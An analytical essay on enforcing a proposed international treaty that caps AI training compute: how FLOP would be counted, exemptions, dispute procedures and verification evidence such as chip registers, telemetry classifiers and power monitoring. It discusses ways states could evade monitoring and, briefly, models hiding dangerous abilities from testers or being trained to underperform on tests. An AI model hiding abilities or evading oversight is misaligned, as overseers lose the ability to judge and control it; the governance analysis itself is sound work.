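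The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires advance approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs need no approval. The limit is 10^23 FLOP for further training of a model after its main training run, and for any training of models that existed before the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimated that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

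They cite as a precedent the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They argue that numerical caps prevent disputes about the meaning of vaguer words. But countries can still dispute the measurements. In the 1980s American officials, relying on contested estimates from seismic waves, said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the cap.

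A court could apply a limit of 10^24 FLOP without deciding whether that was the right number, which specialists disagree about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which would ban training above a FLOP limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10^24, another proposal sets it at 10^25, and the remaining two set it at 10^27. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would therefore be illegal under the first two and could be lawful under the others.

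Researchers also disagree about whether training compute is a good measure of risk, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). Some favour compute thresholds, some reject them, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures. Governments would settle this question when they signed the treaty, so judges would not have to decide it.

### One training run, three totals

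Even a numerical limit can leave a legal question open. Suppose that a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, the fragments of text from which a model learns. The rule of thumb gives:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

This is below 10^24. Now suppose that another model of the same size wrote 1.5 trillion of those tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third as many as training, because the computer doesn't have to work out how to adjust the parameters. Writing the text therefore took:

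2 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^12) = 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP

The two figures add up to 1.05 × 10^24, 5% over the limit. Both governments could accept all these numbers and still disagree about whether the run was lawful.

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that "optimizes an AI's parameters". Writing text does not change parameters, so the accused government could say that only the 8.4 × 10^23 counts. It could add that the draft mentions data generation elsewhere, in a broader definition of the methods used to create frontier models, so the drafters could have included it here too. The applicant would reply that this reading defeats the treaty's purpose, since developers could move computation out of training and into writing better training data. International courts consider a treaty's purpose, but they are reluctant to use it to add what the text leaves out,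 so the accused government would probably win.

An argument that computation used to generate synthetic data doesn't count toward training would probably fail under wording like the European Union's. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how to apply the AI Act to such models. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that developers must count all computation that contributes directly to parameter updates, including the generation of synthetic data. Naming synthetic data settles a point that the word "directly" alone would have left open to argument.

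The count could go further still. Some models are distilled, meaning that a developer trains them to imitate a larger model. For these, the EU count also includes the computation behind the original, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. Suppose that a treaty extended this rule to every model that writes training data, and that the model in the example had itself taken 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train:

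| What the treaty counts | Total FLOP | Over 10^24? |
|---|---|---|
| Only computation that adjusts the new model's parameters | 8.4 × 10^23 | No |
| That, and writing the synthetic data | 1.05 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Both, and training the model that wrote the data | 1.89 × 10^24 | Yes |

Including synthetic data also raises the question of whether to count the data that developers discard, since they often discard some of it. If the other model generated 1.5 trillion tokens but the developer trained on only 1 trillion of them, counting just those would give 9.8 × 10^23, slightly below the limit. Counting all 1.5 trillion would again give 1.05 × 10^24.

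The draft also leaves unclear whether computation from successive runs is added together. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and then train it further in five rounds of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each. No single run would exceed its own ceiling, but the total would be 1.35 × 10^24 FLOP. The AI Act avoids this ambiguity by referring to the "cumulative" amount of computation.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, proposed a useful default of counting everything that contributes directly to the parameter updates unless it meets the criteria for an exclusion. If a developer invented a technique that the treaty's drafters had not foreseen, its government would then have to show that an exclusion applied.

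### Limits on capability and method

Scher and colleagues wrote that they would prefer to limit what models can do, but that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A court would also struggle to apply their definition of superintelligence, because no safe experiment could show whether a model was able to destroy humanity. A treaty could instead name a test and a maximum score. Judges could apply that rule easily, but only after the model existed, and a developer might train the model to do badly on the test.

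Rules about training methods vary more in how easily a court could apply them. Under the draft, training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an official list. If B suspected that A had used an unlisted technique, a court-appointed expert could compare A's training code with the list. The parties might argue about whether a modified technique still counted as the listed one, but that is a fairly narrow question.

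The draft's rules on research are much vaguer. They restrict improvements in training that would "significantly increase" a model's capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed to build one. If a laboratory found a way to train equally good models with 40% less computation, judges would have no obvious way to decide whether that reduction was dramatic. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. That reduction would surely count as dramatic, but few cases would be so clear.

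The earlier draft restricted any improvement to frontier methods that would make models more capable or more efficient. Judges could apply this more easily than the later version, because even an efficiency gain of 1% would count. It would also restrict much ordinary engineering, which is presumably why the later version is narrower. Both versions make the rule easier to apply by letting an official body classify research as either monitored or forbidden. A court could then ask whether that body had forbidden a technique before the laboratory worked on it.

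### Calling a large run safety research

Both drafts allow exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that officials consider safe. An exempt run may exceed 10^24 FLOP, but a government cannot grant itself an exemption. In the later draft, the treaty's technical body decides, subject to a veto by the treaty's governing council. The earlier draft required the council to agree by a two-thirds majority.

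Suppose that a treaty instead let each government issue its own permits "for purposes of safety research", as the whaling treaty does for science. State A permits a run that trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, using about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It says it wants to learn whether more capable models are better at hiding dangerous abilities from testers. B says that A is building a commercial product. Under the whaling test, the judges would ask whether the programme involves research and whether its design and implementation are reasonable in relation to its stated aims:

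| Factor | Japan's whaling | A's training run |
|---|---|---|
| Is there research? | Yes, scientists collected data systematically | Yes, if researchers set out questions and run experiments |
| Alternatives | Japan had not properly studied non-lethal methods | Could A study existing models or train a smaller one? |
| Scale | Japan barely explained the choices behind 850 whales | Why 15 trillion tokens, when 2 trillion would keep the run below 10^24? |
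| Plan and practice | Catches fell far short, but the plan stayed the same | Did the run match the declared size, and did the promised experiments follow? |
| Time frame | No end date | When does the study end, and what happens to the model then? |
| Output | Two peer-reviewed papers, neither on the stated aims | Has A reported results that answer its question? |
| Cooperation | Little contact with other researchers | Can outside safety researchers examine the model? |

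The comparison works best for alternatives and scale, because the judges could rely largely on A's own documents. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them available to download. A would have to explain why studying those models could not answer its question. If A had no good reason for the number of tokens either, and each unexplained choice made the model more commercially competitive, B could argue that the safety study was a pretext.

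A court would find it hard to rule against a better-prepared government. To study how highly capable models deceive testers, researchers need a highly capable model, so A's aim could justify training a model of almost any size. Scientists could at least calculate how many whales Japan's aims required. If the judges again declined to weigh the importance of the objectives, they could not rule that the risk outweighed the value of the knowledge.

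Whaling and AI training also differ in how they cause harm. Killing 850 whales does roughly twice the damage of killing 425, so it makes sense to ask whether a smaller catch would have been enough. With AI, the danger may come from a single model that passes some unknown level of ability. If 6 × 10^24 FLOP is enough to produce such a model, cutting A's run from 6.3 to 6.1 × 10^24 would not reduce the danger, even though it would make A's plan look more careful.

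A court would also learn less from A's scientific output and cooperation than the Court did from Japan's. The Court could look back over several whaling seasons, but A's run might end within weeks, before anyone could expect a paper. A might also have good reasons not to publish a method for hiding dangerous abilities.

The hardest problem is dual use, because the model A needs for its research may also be one a company could sell. The whaling treaty allows the sale of the meat, but an AI treaty could be stricter. It could require, for instance, that a model trained under a research exemption stay at a named site, that nobody use it commercially, and that inspectors seal or delete it when the study ends. Judges could check whether A had met those conditions without judging its ministers' motives. A would break the treaty by offering the model to paying customers, even if the research was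 genuine.

### Approval before the run starts

The draft by Scher and colleagues would avoid much of this by requiring approval in advance. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP begins, the government must report the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing. If A started without their approval, B could prove a breach by showing that the run was large enough to need approval and did not have it.

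This makes accusations easier to judge, but creates a new kind of dispute about refusals. Suppose Brazil wants to train a model for reading hospital scans, and one inspector refuses in order to protect a company at home. The draft does not require the inspector to give reasons. If a treaty required reasons, a court could examine the refusal much as it examined Japan's permits, by asking whether the decision was reasonable in relation to the treaty's aims.

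The earlier draft protected applicants somewhat better, because a run counted as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days. The agency could extend this period as often as it liked, but governments could appeal against excessive delays. The later version has no such deadline, so an inspector could block a run by doing nothing. But automatic approval could let a dangerous run go ahead because the agency is short of staff.

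### What the treaty could presume

Under both drafts, AI development that breaks the limits on training without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Because of this presumption, B would not have to prove what A was trying to do, the kind of question that divided the judges in the Myanmar case. B would still have to prove that A's run exceeded a limit.

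A good argument for this presumption is that an oversized run may be equally dangerous whatever the developer intended. But the presumption also turns a breach of a numerical limit into a breach of the treaty's central ban. The draft allows "protective actions" against a state that is breaking the treaty to develop superintelligence, and these include military attacks on AI hardware as a last resort. In the synthetic-data example, a government that went 5% over the limit because it had misunderstood the counting rule could face the same accusation as one that had hidden a huge data centre.

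The draft does not say whether A could rebut the presumption. The AI Act presumes that a model above its threshold has "high-impact capabilities", but Technology's Legal Edge notes that the developer may contest its classification as a systemic risk. An AI treaty could similarly let A show that it had made an honest mistake and reported it promptly. The run would then still be unlawful, but it would not count as an attempt to build superintelligence.

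A presumption about missing records would do more to help B prove its case. Suppose inspectors find that A ran 10,000 chips for ten days, enough for about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and A will not reveal what it used them for. The treaty could require the court to presume that all of this computation went into a single training run unless A proved otherwise. If A had used the chips to answer customers' questions, it should be able to produce the records. This is fairer than presuming guilt from possession of chips alone, because A can avoid the presumption by keeping ordinary logs and showing them to inspectors in confidence.

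### A council instead of a court

No court would decide any of these questions under the draft by Scher and colleagues. A state with a complaint notifies the accused government, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. An unresolved complaint goes to an executive council, whose first members are the United States and China. The council can order more monitoring, make a state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions.

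The council decides by consensus, so if the United States accused China of a forbidden training run, China could block the finding. In the earlier draft, the council consisted of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states. It could find a violation by majority vote, so the other members could have outvoted the accused state.

Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council as more flexible and closer to the real distribution of power. They also hope the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before taking protective actions. The design is realistic, because neither country would readily let thirteen others overrule it on a matter of national security. But it is weakest in a dispute between the two members, the kind most likely to end in force, because each could block a finding against itself. The council is also supposed to review protective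 actions, and each member could block a finding against itself in those reviews too.

Scher and colleagues based part of their procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which, they note, also encourages its parties to refer disputes to the ICJ where appropriate. An AI treaty could give a court a similar limited role without letting it decide on sanctions or force. For example, a small panel of judges could decide within days whether synthetic data counts towards the limit. The two governments might accept this more easily than a general right to sue, particularly if they agreed to it before either knew which answer it would prefer.

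### Limits that go out of date

A limit that is safe when governments sign the treaty may not stay safe, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10^24 FLOP today. At the slowest rate, it would take about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years, when the draft's first review conference would meet. At the fastest, the amount needed would fall below 10^22 FLOP within 14 months, and developers could then train such a model without asking anyone.

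Barnett, who also worked on the draft by Scher and colleagues, concludes that a lasting limit would need restrictions on research too. Effective restrictions would slow the decline, but the vague wording of the research rules would then matter much more.

The draft also lets officials change the numbers without amending the whole treaty. If delay would be dangerous, the head of the technical body can lower a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the change lapses unless the council approves it. A court should have little trouble applying the new threshold, because even a government that never agreed to the number would have agreed to the procedure for changing it. Unlike the whaling treaty, the AI draft gives members no right to opt out of a change by objecting. The draft should specify which limit applies to a run that is already under way when the number changes.

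Updating the threshold would not catch every highly capable model. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways to get such a model while staying under a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or let the finished model do more computation each time it answers a question. The draft's ceiling on further training covers some of these methods, but the draft's definition of training does not include running a model for longer. If A ran a model for longer and it proved dangerous, a court would have to find that A had kept to the limit on training.

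Limits on computation are therefore most useful alongside powers to act on what inspectors learn during a run. Under the draft, if monitoring reveals worrying abilities, the technical body can order a pause until it considers the run safe, so nobody has to predict those abilities. If A ignored the order, judges would not have to measure the abilities, because B would only have to prove that the body had issued the order and that A had kept training.

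## What evidence could show what a training run was

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and B says that A ran one in June at a declared data centre. The site has 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so it could have completed about 10^25 operations that month, ten times the limit. A replies that the chips spent June on inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions without changing its parameters. The treaty permits inference.

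B may have to prove that A trained a model, that the run exceeded the limit, and that it did not qualify for an exemption. Most kinds of evidence help with only some of this:

| Evidence | Did A train a model? | How large was the run? | What was it for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | No | Gives an upper limit | No |
| Declared code and logs | Yes, if genuine | Yes, if complete | Often |
| Re-running declared work | Only for the declared part | Only for the declared part | Rarely |
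| Inspectors' reports | Sometimes | Through chip counts and records | Through documents and interviews |
| Whistleblowers | Yes, if the judges believe them | Roughly | Yes, if they knew |
| Power and telemetry | Probably | Weakly | No |

### Registers, logs and repeated calculations

A chip register lists who owns each AI chip and where it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposed that inspectors check such a register by counting the chips at each site and installing cameras to make sure none leave. The register shows only what A could have done. If A's site had 10,000 chips, A could have broken the limit, but the register would not show whether it did. If the site had 300, they could have performed only about 3 × 10^23 operations in June, which is below the limit. The register alone would then clear A, provided that it was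 complete and the chips had not worked with others elsewhere.

Logs can show what the chips did, but A writes them. Hashes are a partial safeguard. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that records signed hashes of the data and the finished model during training, so that an inspector can later detect tampering. The hashes cannot show that a log was true when A created it.

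*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes another proposal, which ties the records more closely to the chips. Software built into each chip would regularly save snapshots of the model's parameters and send hashes of them to a server that inspectors trust. Inference doesn't change the parameters, so if two snapshots of the same model differed, B would have good evidence of training.

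*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors could then pick hashes at random and require A to produce the original data for checking in a secure facility. If 0.1% of A's records were false, 3,200 random checks would find at least one false record about 96% of the time (1 − 0.999^3200). Because the device records traffic and not computation, A could still train a model inside the building, although it would struggle to get the model out unnoticed.

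An expert can check an ordinary calculation by repeating it, but training is harder to repeat because it begins with random parameters. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two runs of the same procedure with different starting values produce different, equally valid models. An expert can instead start from one of A's saved snapshots, repeat a short stretch of training on the same data, and allow for small differences. A match supports A's account of that stretch, but it cannot show what A did with chips or hours it left out of the declaration. The work would also expose valuable code and data, so Scher and Thiergart suggest doing it in a data centre that both governments trust, though they admit this would be hard to arrange.

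Combined with the register, verified records can rule out a breach. A's 10,000 chips had 7.2 million chip-hours in June:

| Chip-hours A can account for | Chip-hours left | Most FLOP possible in the rest | Enough for a forbidden run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 million | 0.2 million | 2.9 × 10^23 | No |
| 6.0 million | 1.2 million | 1.7 × 10^24 | Yes |

A would have to account for just over 90% of the time to clear itself. If it could not, B would have shown only that A had enough unexplained time for a forbidden run, unless the treaty required the court to presume that unexplained computation was training.

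### What people can add

Inspectors can count chips, read meters, copy logs and interview staff, but they cannot see what a running chip is computing. Their most conclusive finding would be that the chips had no power. When monitoring leaves doubt, Koopmanschap and Barten's fallback is to switch the hardware off and continuously check that it stays off.

An engineer who worked on the run could tell the court things that meters don't measure, such as who ordered it and what the model was for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower programmes and interviews among the simplest methods to introduce. Their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie. Intelligence agencies may learn more, but outsiders have difficulty verifying their reports.

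A court would also be cautious about a single witness. In the Corfu Channel case, a former naval officer described the loading of mines, but the judges found his account inconclusive. A whistleblower would be more useful to B if they named the building, the dates and the files, because inspectors could then check the account against the logs.

### Telling training from other work

A workload classifier is a program that uses measurements such as power draw to infer what a chip is computing. Training needs extra computation to adjust the model's parameters, and that computation shows up in the chip's power draw.

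Researchers tested several kinds of measurement in 2026. Telemetry consists of the chip's own readings, such as its temperature, memory use and power draw. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) recorded nine of these readings once a second. An outside probe does not depend on the operator's software. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used one clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulated data for a meter covering a whole data centre. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether the work done by one H200 matched the operator's declaration.

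| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, June | 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy; caught 98.9% of training, with 3.06% false alarms |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, September | 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads | 97% accuracy on language models that the classifier had not seen |
| Kimpson and colleagues, October | 200 simulated five-minute traces with a large training run and 200 without, at each setting | Caught at least 96% of training, with 1% false alarms |
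| Kimpson, November | 23.4 hours of recordings, using a model with 168 million parameters | Caught all 188 episodes of undeclared training, with one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work |

Deliberate disguise lowered detection in some of these experiments.

Rahman and Tajdari's program divides the readings into 30-second stretches and calculates features such as average power and how regularly it rises and falls. Then 400 decision trees, or sets of yes-or-no rules, vote on whether the chip was training. The researchers also built the program on data from eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this until each model had been left out once. On undisguised work it was at least 99% accurate every time, so a court need not reject such evidence just because A uses a new chip model. But B would have to prove that the readings were genuine, which the researchers say requires protected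 sensors, signed transmissions and a way to confirm that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

Gargiulo and Kulp's probe avoids much of that problem, but someone has to install and guard it. They tested it on only one chip, so their result does not show how well it would work on other hardware.

The October study tried to detect training from a regular rise and fall in a site's power draw. This pattern occurs because many chips training one model together alternate between computing and exchanging results, about once a second. In the study, other loads with a similar cycle also set off the detector, including repetitive non-AI calculations and inference requests that arrive at regular intervals. Large batches of inference may have such a cycle too. If A could show that it had been processing a batch of documents at the time, its explanation would fit the power data as well as B's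 accusation.

Kimpson's November method compares the current with recordings of permitted work, so an alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, not that it was training. The system was in alarm almost all the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI. It also flagged training in which the software discarded every change to the parameters, so an alarm does not prove that A produced a model. Kimpson compares these alarms to anomalies in nuclear inspections, which lead inspectors to investigate but do not by themselves establish a violation.

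The single false alarm is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours and ran declared inference for less than half an hour. The system raised no alarm in that half hour, but that is too little data to rule out a true rate of about six false alarms an hour. A's lawyers could also ask how B's experts made their reference recordings. When Kimpson used references from a few minutes of one session, 29% of the same kind of inference on other days was wrongly flagged.

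None of the four studies measured a real data centre with thousands of chips, so B's experts would have to explain why results from a laboratory or a simulation apply to A's site.

### How much an alarm proves

When a classifier is right 97% of the time, an accusation based on it can be less than 97% likely to be true, because that likelihood also depends on how common prohibited work is. In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, 55% of the samples were training. If most governments keep to a treaty, prohibited work will be much rarer than that among the workloads inspectors sample.

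Suppose that inspectors sample 10,000 workloads, of which 1% are prohibited. A classifier catches 97% of the prohibited ones and wrongly flags 3% of the others. These rates are illustrative, though close to those in the experiments. If the inspectors apply a second and a third independent test with the same error rates to every workload that has set off an alarm, the numbers are:

| | Prohibited workloads | Permitted workloads | Chance of a breach |
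|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| After one alarm | 97 | 297 | 25% |
| After two alarms | 94 | 9 | 91% |
| After three alarms | 91 | 0.3 | 99.7% |

After one alarm, permitted workloads outnumber prohibited ones by about three to one, because 3% of the many permitted workloads is more than 97% of the few prohibited ones. The result depends heavily on the starting rate. If only one workload in 1,000 is prohibited, the chance of a breach is 3% after one alarm and 51% after two. If inspectors chose the site because a credible whistleblower had named it, the starting rate might be 10%, and the chance of a breach after one alarm would be 78%.

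B's experts could not observe the starting rate, since nobody knows how often governments cheat. They should give the court results for several rates and explain which they find plausible.

The later rows of the table also assume that the tests' errors are independent, which may be false. If a batch of inference has the same rhythm as training, it may set off the detector all day. Two detectors that rely on power readings may also make the same mistake. If half of the permitted workloads that trigger the first alarm also trigger the second, 94 prohibited and about 149 permitted workloads remain after two alarms, and the chance of a breach is 39% instead of 91%. If the same innocent cause always triggers every detector, the second and third alarms add almost no evidence.

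Unrelated sources of evidence are less likely to share a mistake. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: features built into chips, devices that intercept data between chips, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. An unusual power reading and an engineer's testimony are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason, unless the engineer became suspicious only after seeing the reading.

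Continuous monitoring produces more false alarms. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% error rate would give about three false alarms a day at a site obeying the treaty. The October study therefore also used a stricter test that combines the evidence over time. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this test raised three false alarms.

Courts set no percentages for their standards of proof, so none of these figures could determine the ruling. In the example, one alarm would justify an inspection but would not show that a breach was more likely than not. On the assumed rates, two independent alarms would show that. Three might help satisfy a court that demanded much greater certainty, but the figures describe the average flagged workload, and the judges would still have to decide about A's. They would want to know what caused the alarms and whether A's records offered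 an innocent explanation.

### From training to a forbidden run

Even if B proves that A trained a model, the run may have been lawful. The treaty might allow a site to run small training jobs, and these can set off the same detectors as large ones.

The site's energy use gives only a rough estimate of the run's size, because the energy each operation takes varies with the numerical precision and the data. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much undeclared computation could go unnoticed in a power reading, as a share of the chip's capacity for declared work. The last column below applies those shares to A's site, with a monthly capacity of 10^25 operations. This is only an illustration, since the study did not extend its results to whole sites.

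| What inspectors know besides the energy use | Share that could go unnoticed | Operations in a month at A's site |
|---|---|---|
| The precision of the declared work | At least 0.41 and at most 1.16 | 4.1 × 10^24 to 1.16 × 10^25 |
| Also how much energy the declared work takes, from re-running it | Up to 0.34 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Also that any hidden work is of a kind the researchers measured, on chips already in use | Up to 0.059 | 5.9 × 10^23 |

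The share can exceed 1 because the chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. The energy readings could rule out a hidden run above 10^24 FLOP only under the conditions in the last row. To get the two lower figures, inspectors must also know the chips' clock speed, and no method of checking it independently is ready for use. Energy readings are therefore better for checking A's logs than for proving a run's size.

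Finding the model might not show whether A had exceeded the limit either. An expert could count the parameters in the file but could not tell from it how much text A had used for training. A model with 70 billion parameters would be within the limit if A had trained it on 2 trillion tokens, but far over it if A had used 15 trillion. B would need the data logs, the number of training steps or a witness who knew them.

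Physical measurements don't show the purpose of a training run. A run for a safety experiment and a run for a commercial product can use the same code on the same chips and draw the same power. If the treaty exempts safety research, the court would have to judge the run's purpose from plans, staff messages, later experiments and any contracts with customers. A would find this evidence the easiest to withhold.

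### Hidden facilities

All this assumes that B knows where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 taxonomy divides enforcement into keeping monitored chips within the rules, keeping new chips from going unmonitored, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computation needed for a violation falls.

They measure a site's size by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its computing power. A site equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, so satellites can usually detect it if nobody has tried to conceal it. Smaller sites are much harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. They think nobody can fully rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to hide. They caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single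 analysis of public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

This gap is serious if the limit is 10^24 FLOP, because a site with only 1,000 of the chips in the earlier example could reach that limit in about 29 days. If satellites found nothing, a court could conclude that A probably had no huge undeclared site, but it could not rule out a smaller one capable of a forbidden run.

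Finding a suspicious building would not prove much either. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and some factories and cryptocurrency mines draw similar amounts of power. B would still have to show that the building contained AI chips and that A had used them for training.

Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors can follow new chips from the factory. Existing chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest but might still leave about a million unaccounted for.

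Missing chips can be evidence. If A's register lists 50,000 chips and inspectors count 38,000, B has proved that the register is wrong, but not that the other 12,000 trained anything, since A may have sold or scrapped them. If it did, it ought to have records of the sale or disposal.

### Refusing an inspection

If A refuses to let inspectors in, a court need not hold that against it unless the treaty says so. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could also make the refusal a procedural breach. B would then need to prove only that the inspectors had a right to enter and that A turned them away.

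Without such a rule, the value of a refusal as evidence depends on how often innocent governments would also refuse. Suppose one alarm has put the chance of a breach at 25%, and 80% of guilty governments would refuse an inspection. If 40% of innocent governments would also refuse, to protect military or commercial secrets, A's refusal raises the chance of a breach only to about 40%. If the treaty protects secrets so well that only 5% of innocent governments would refuse, A's refusal raises it to about 84%. These rates are also invented, but they show that confidential inspections would help B even if A refused one, because A could no longer easily blame its refusal on the need for secrecy.
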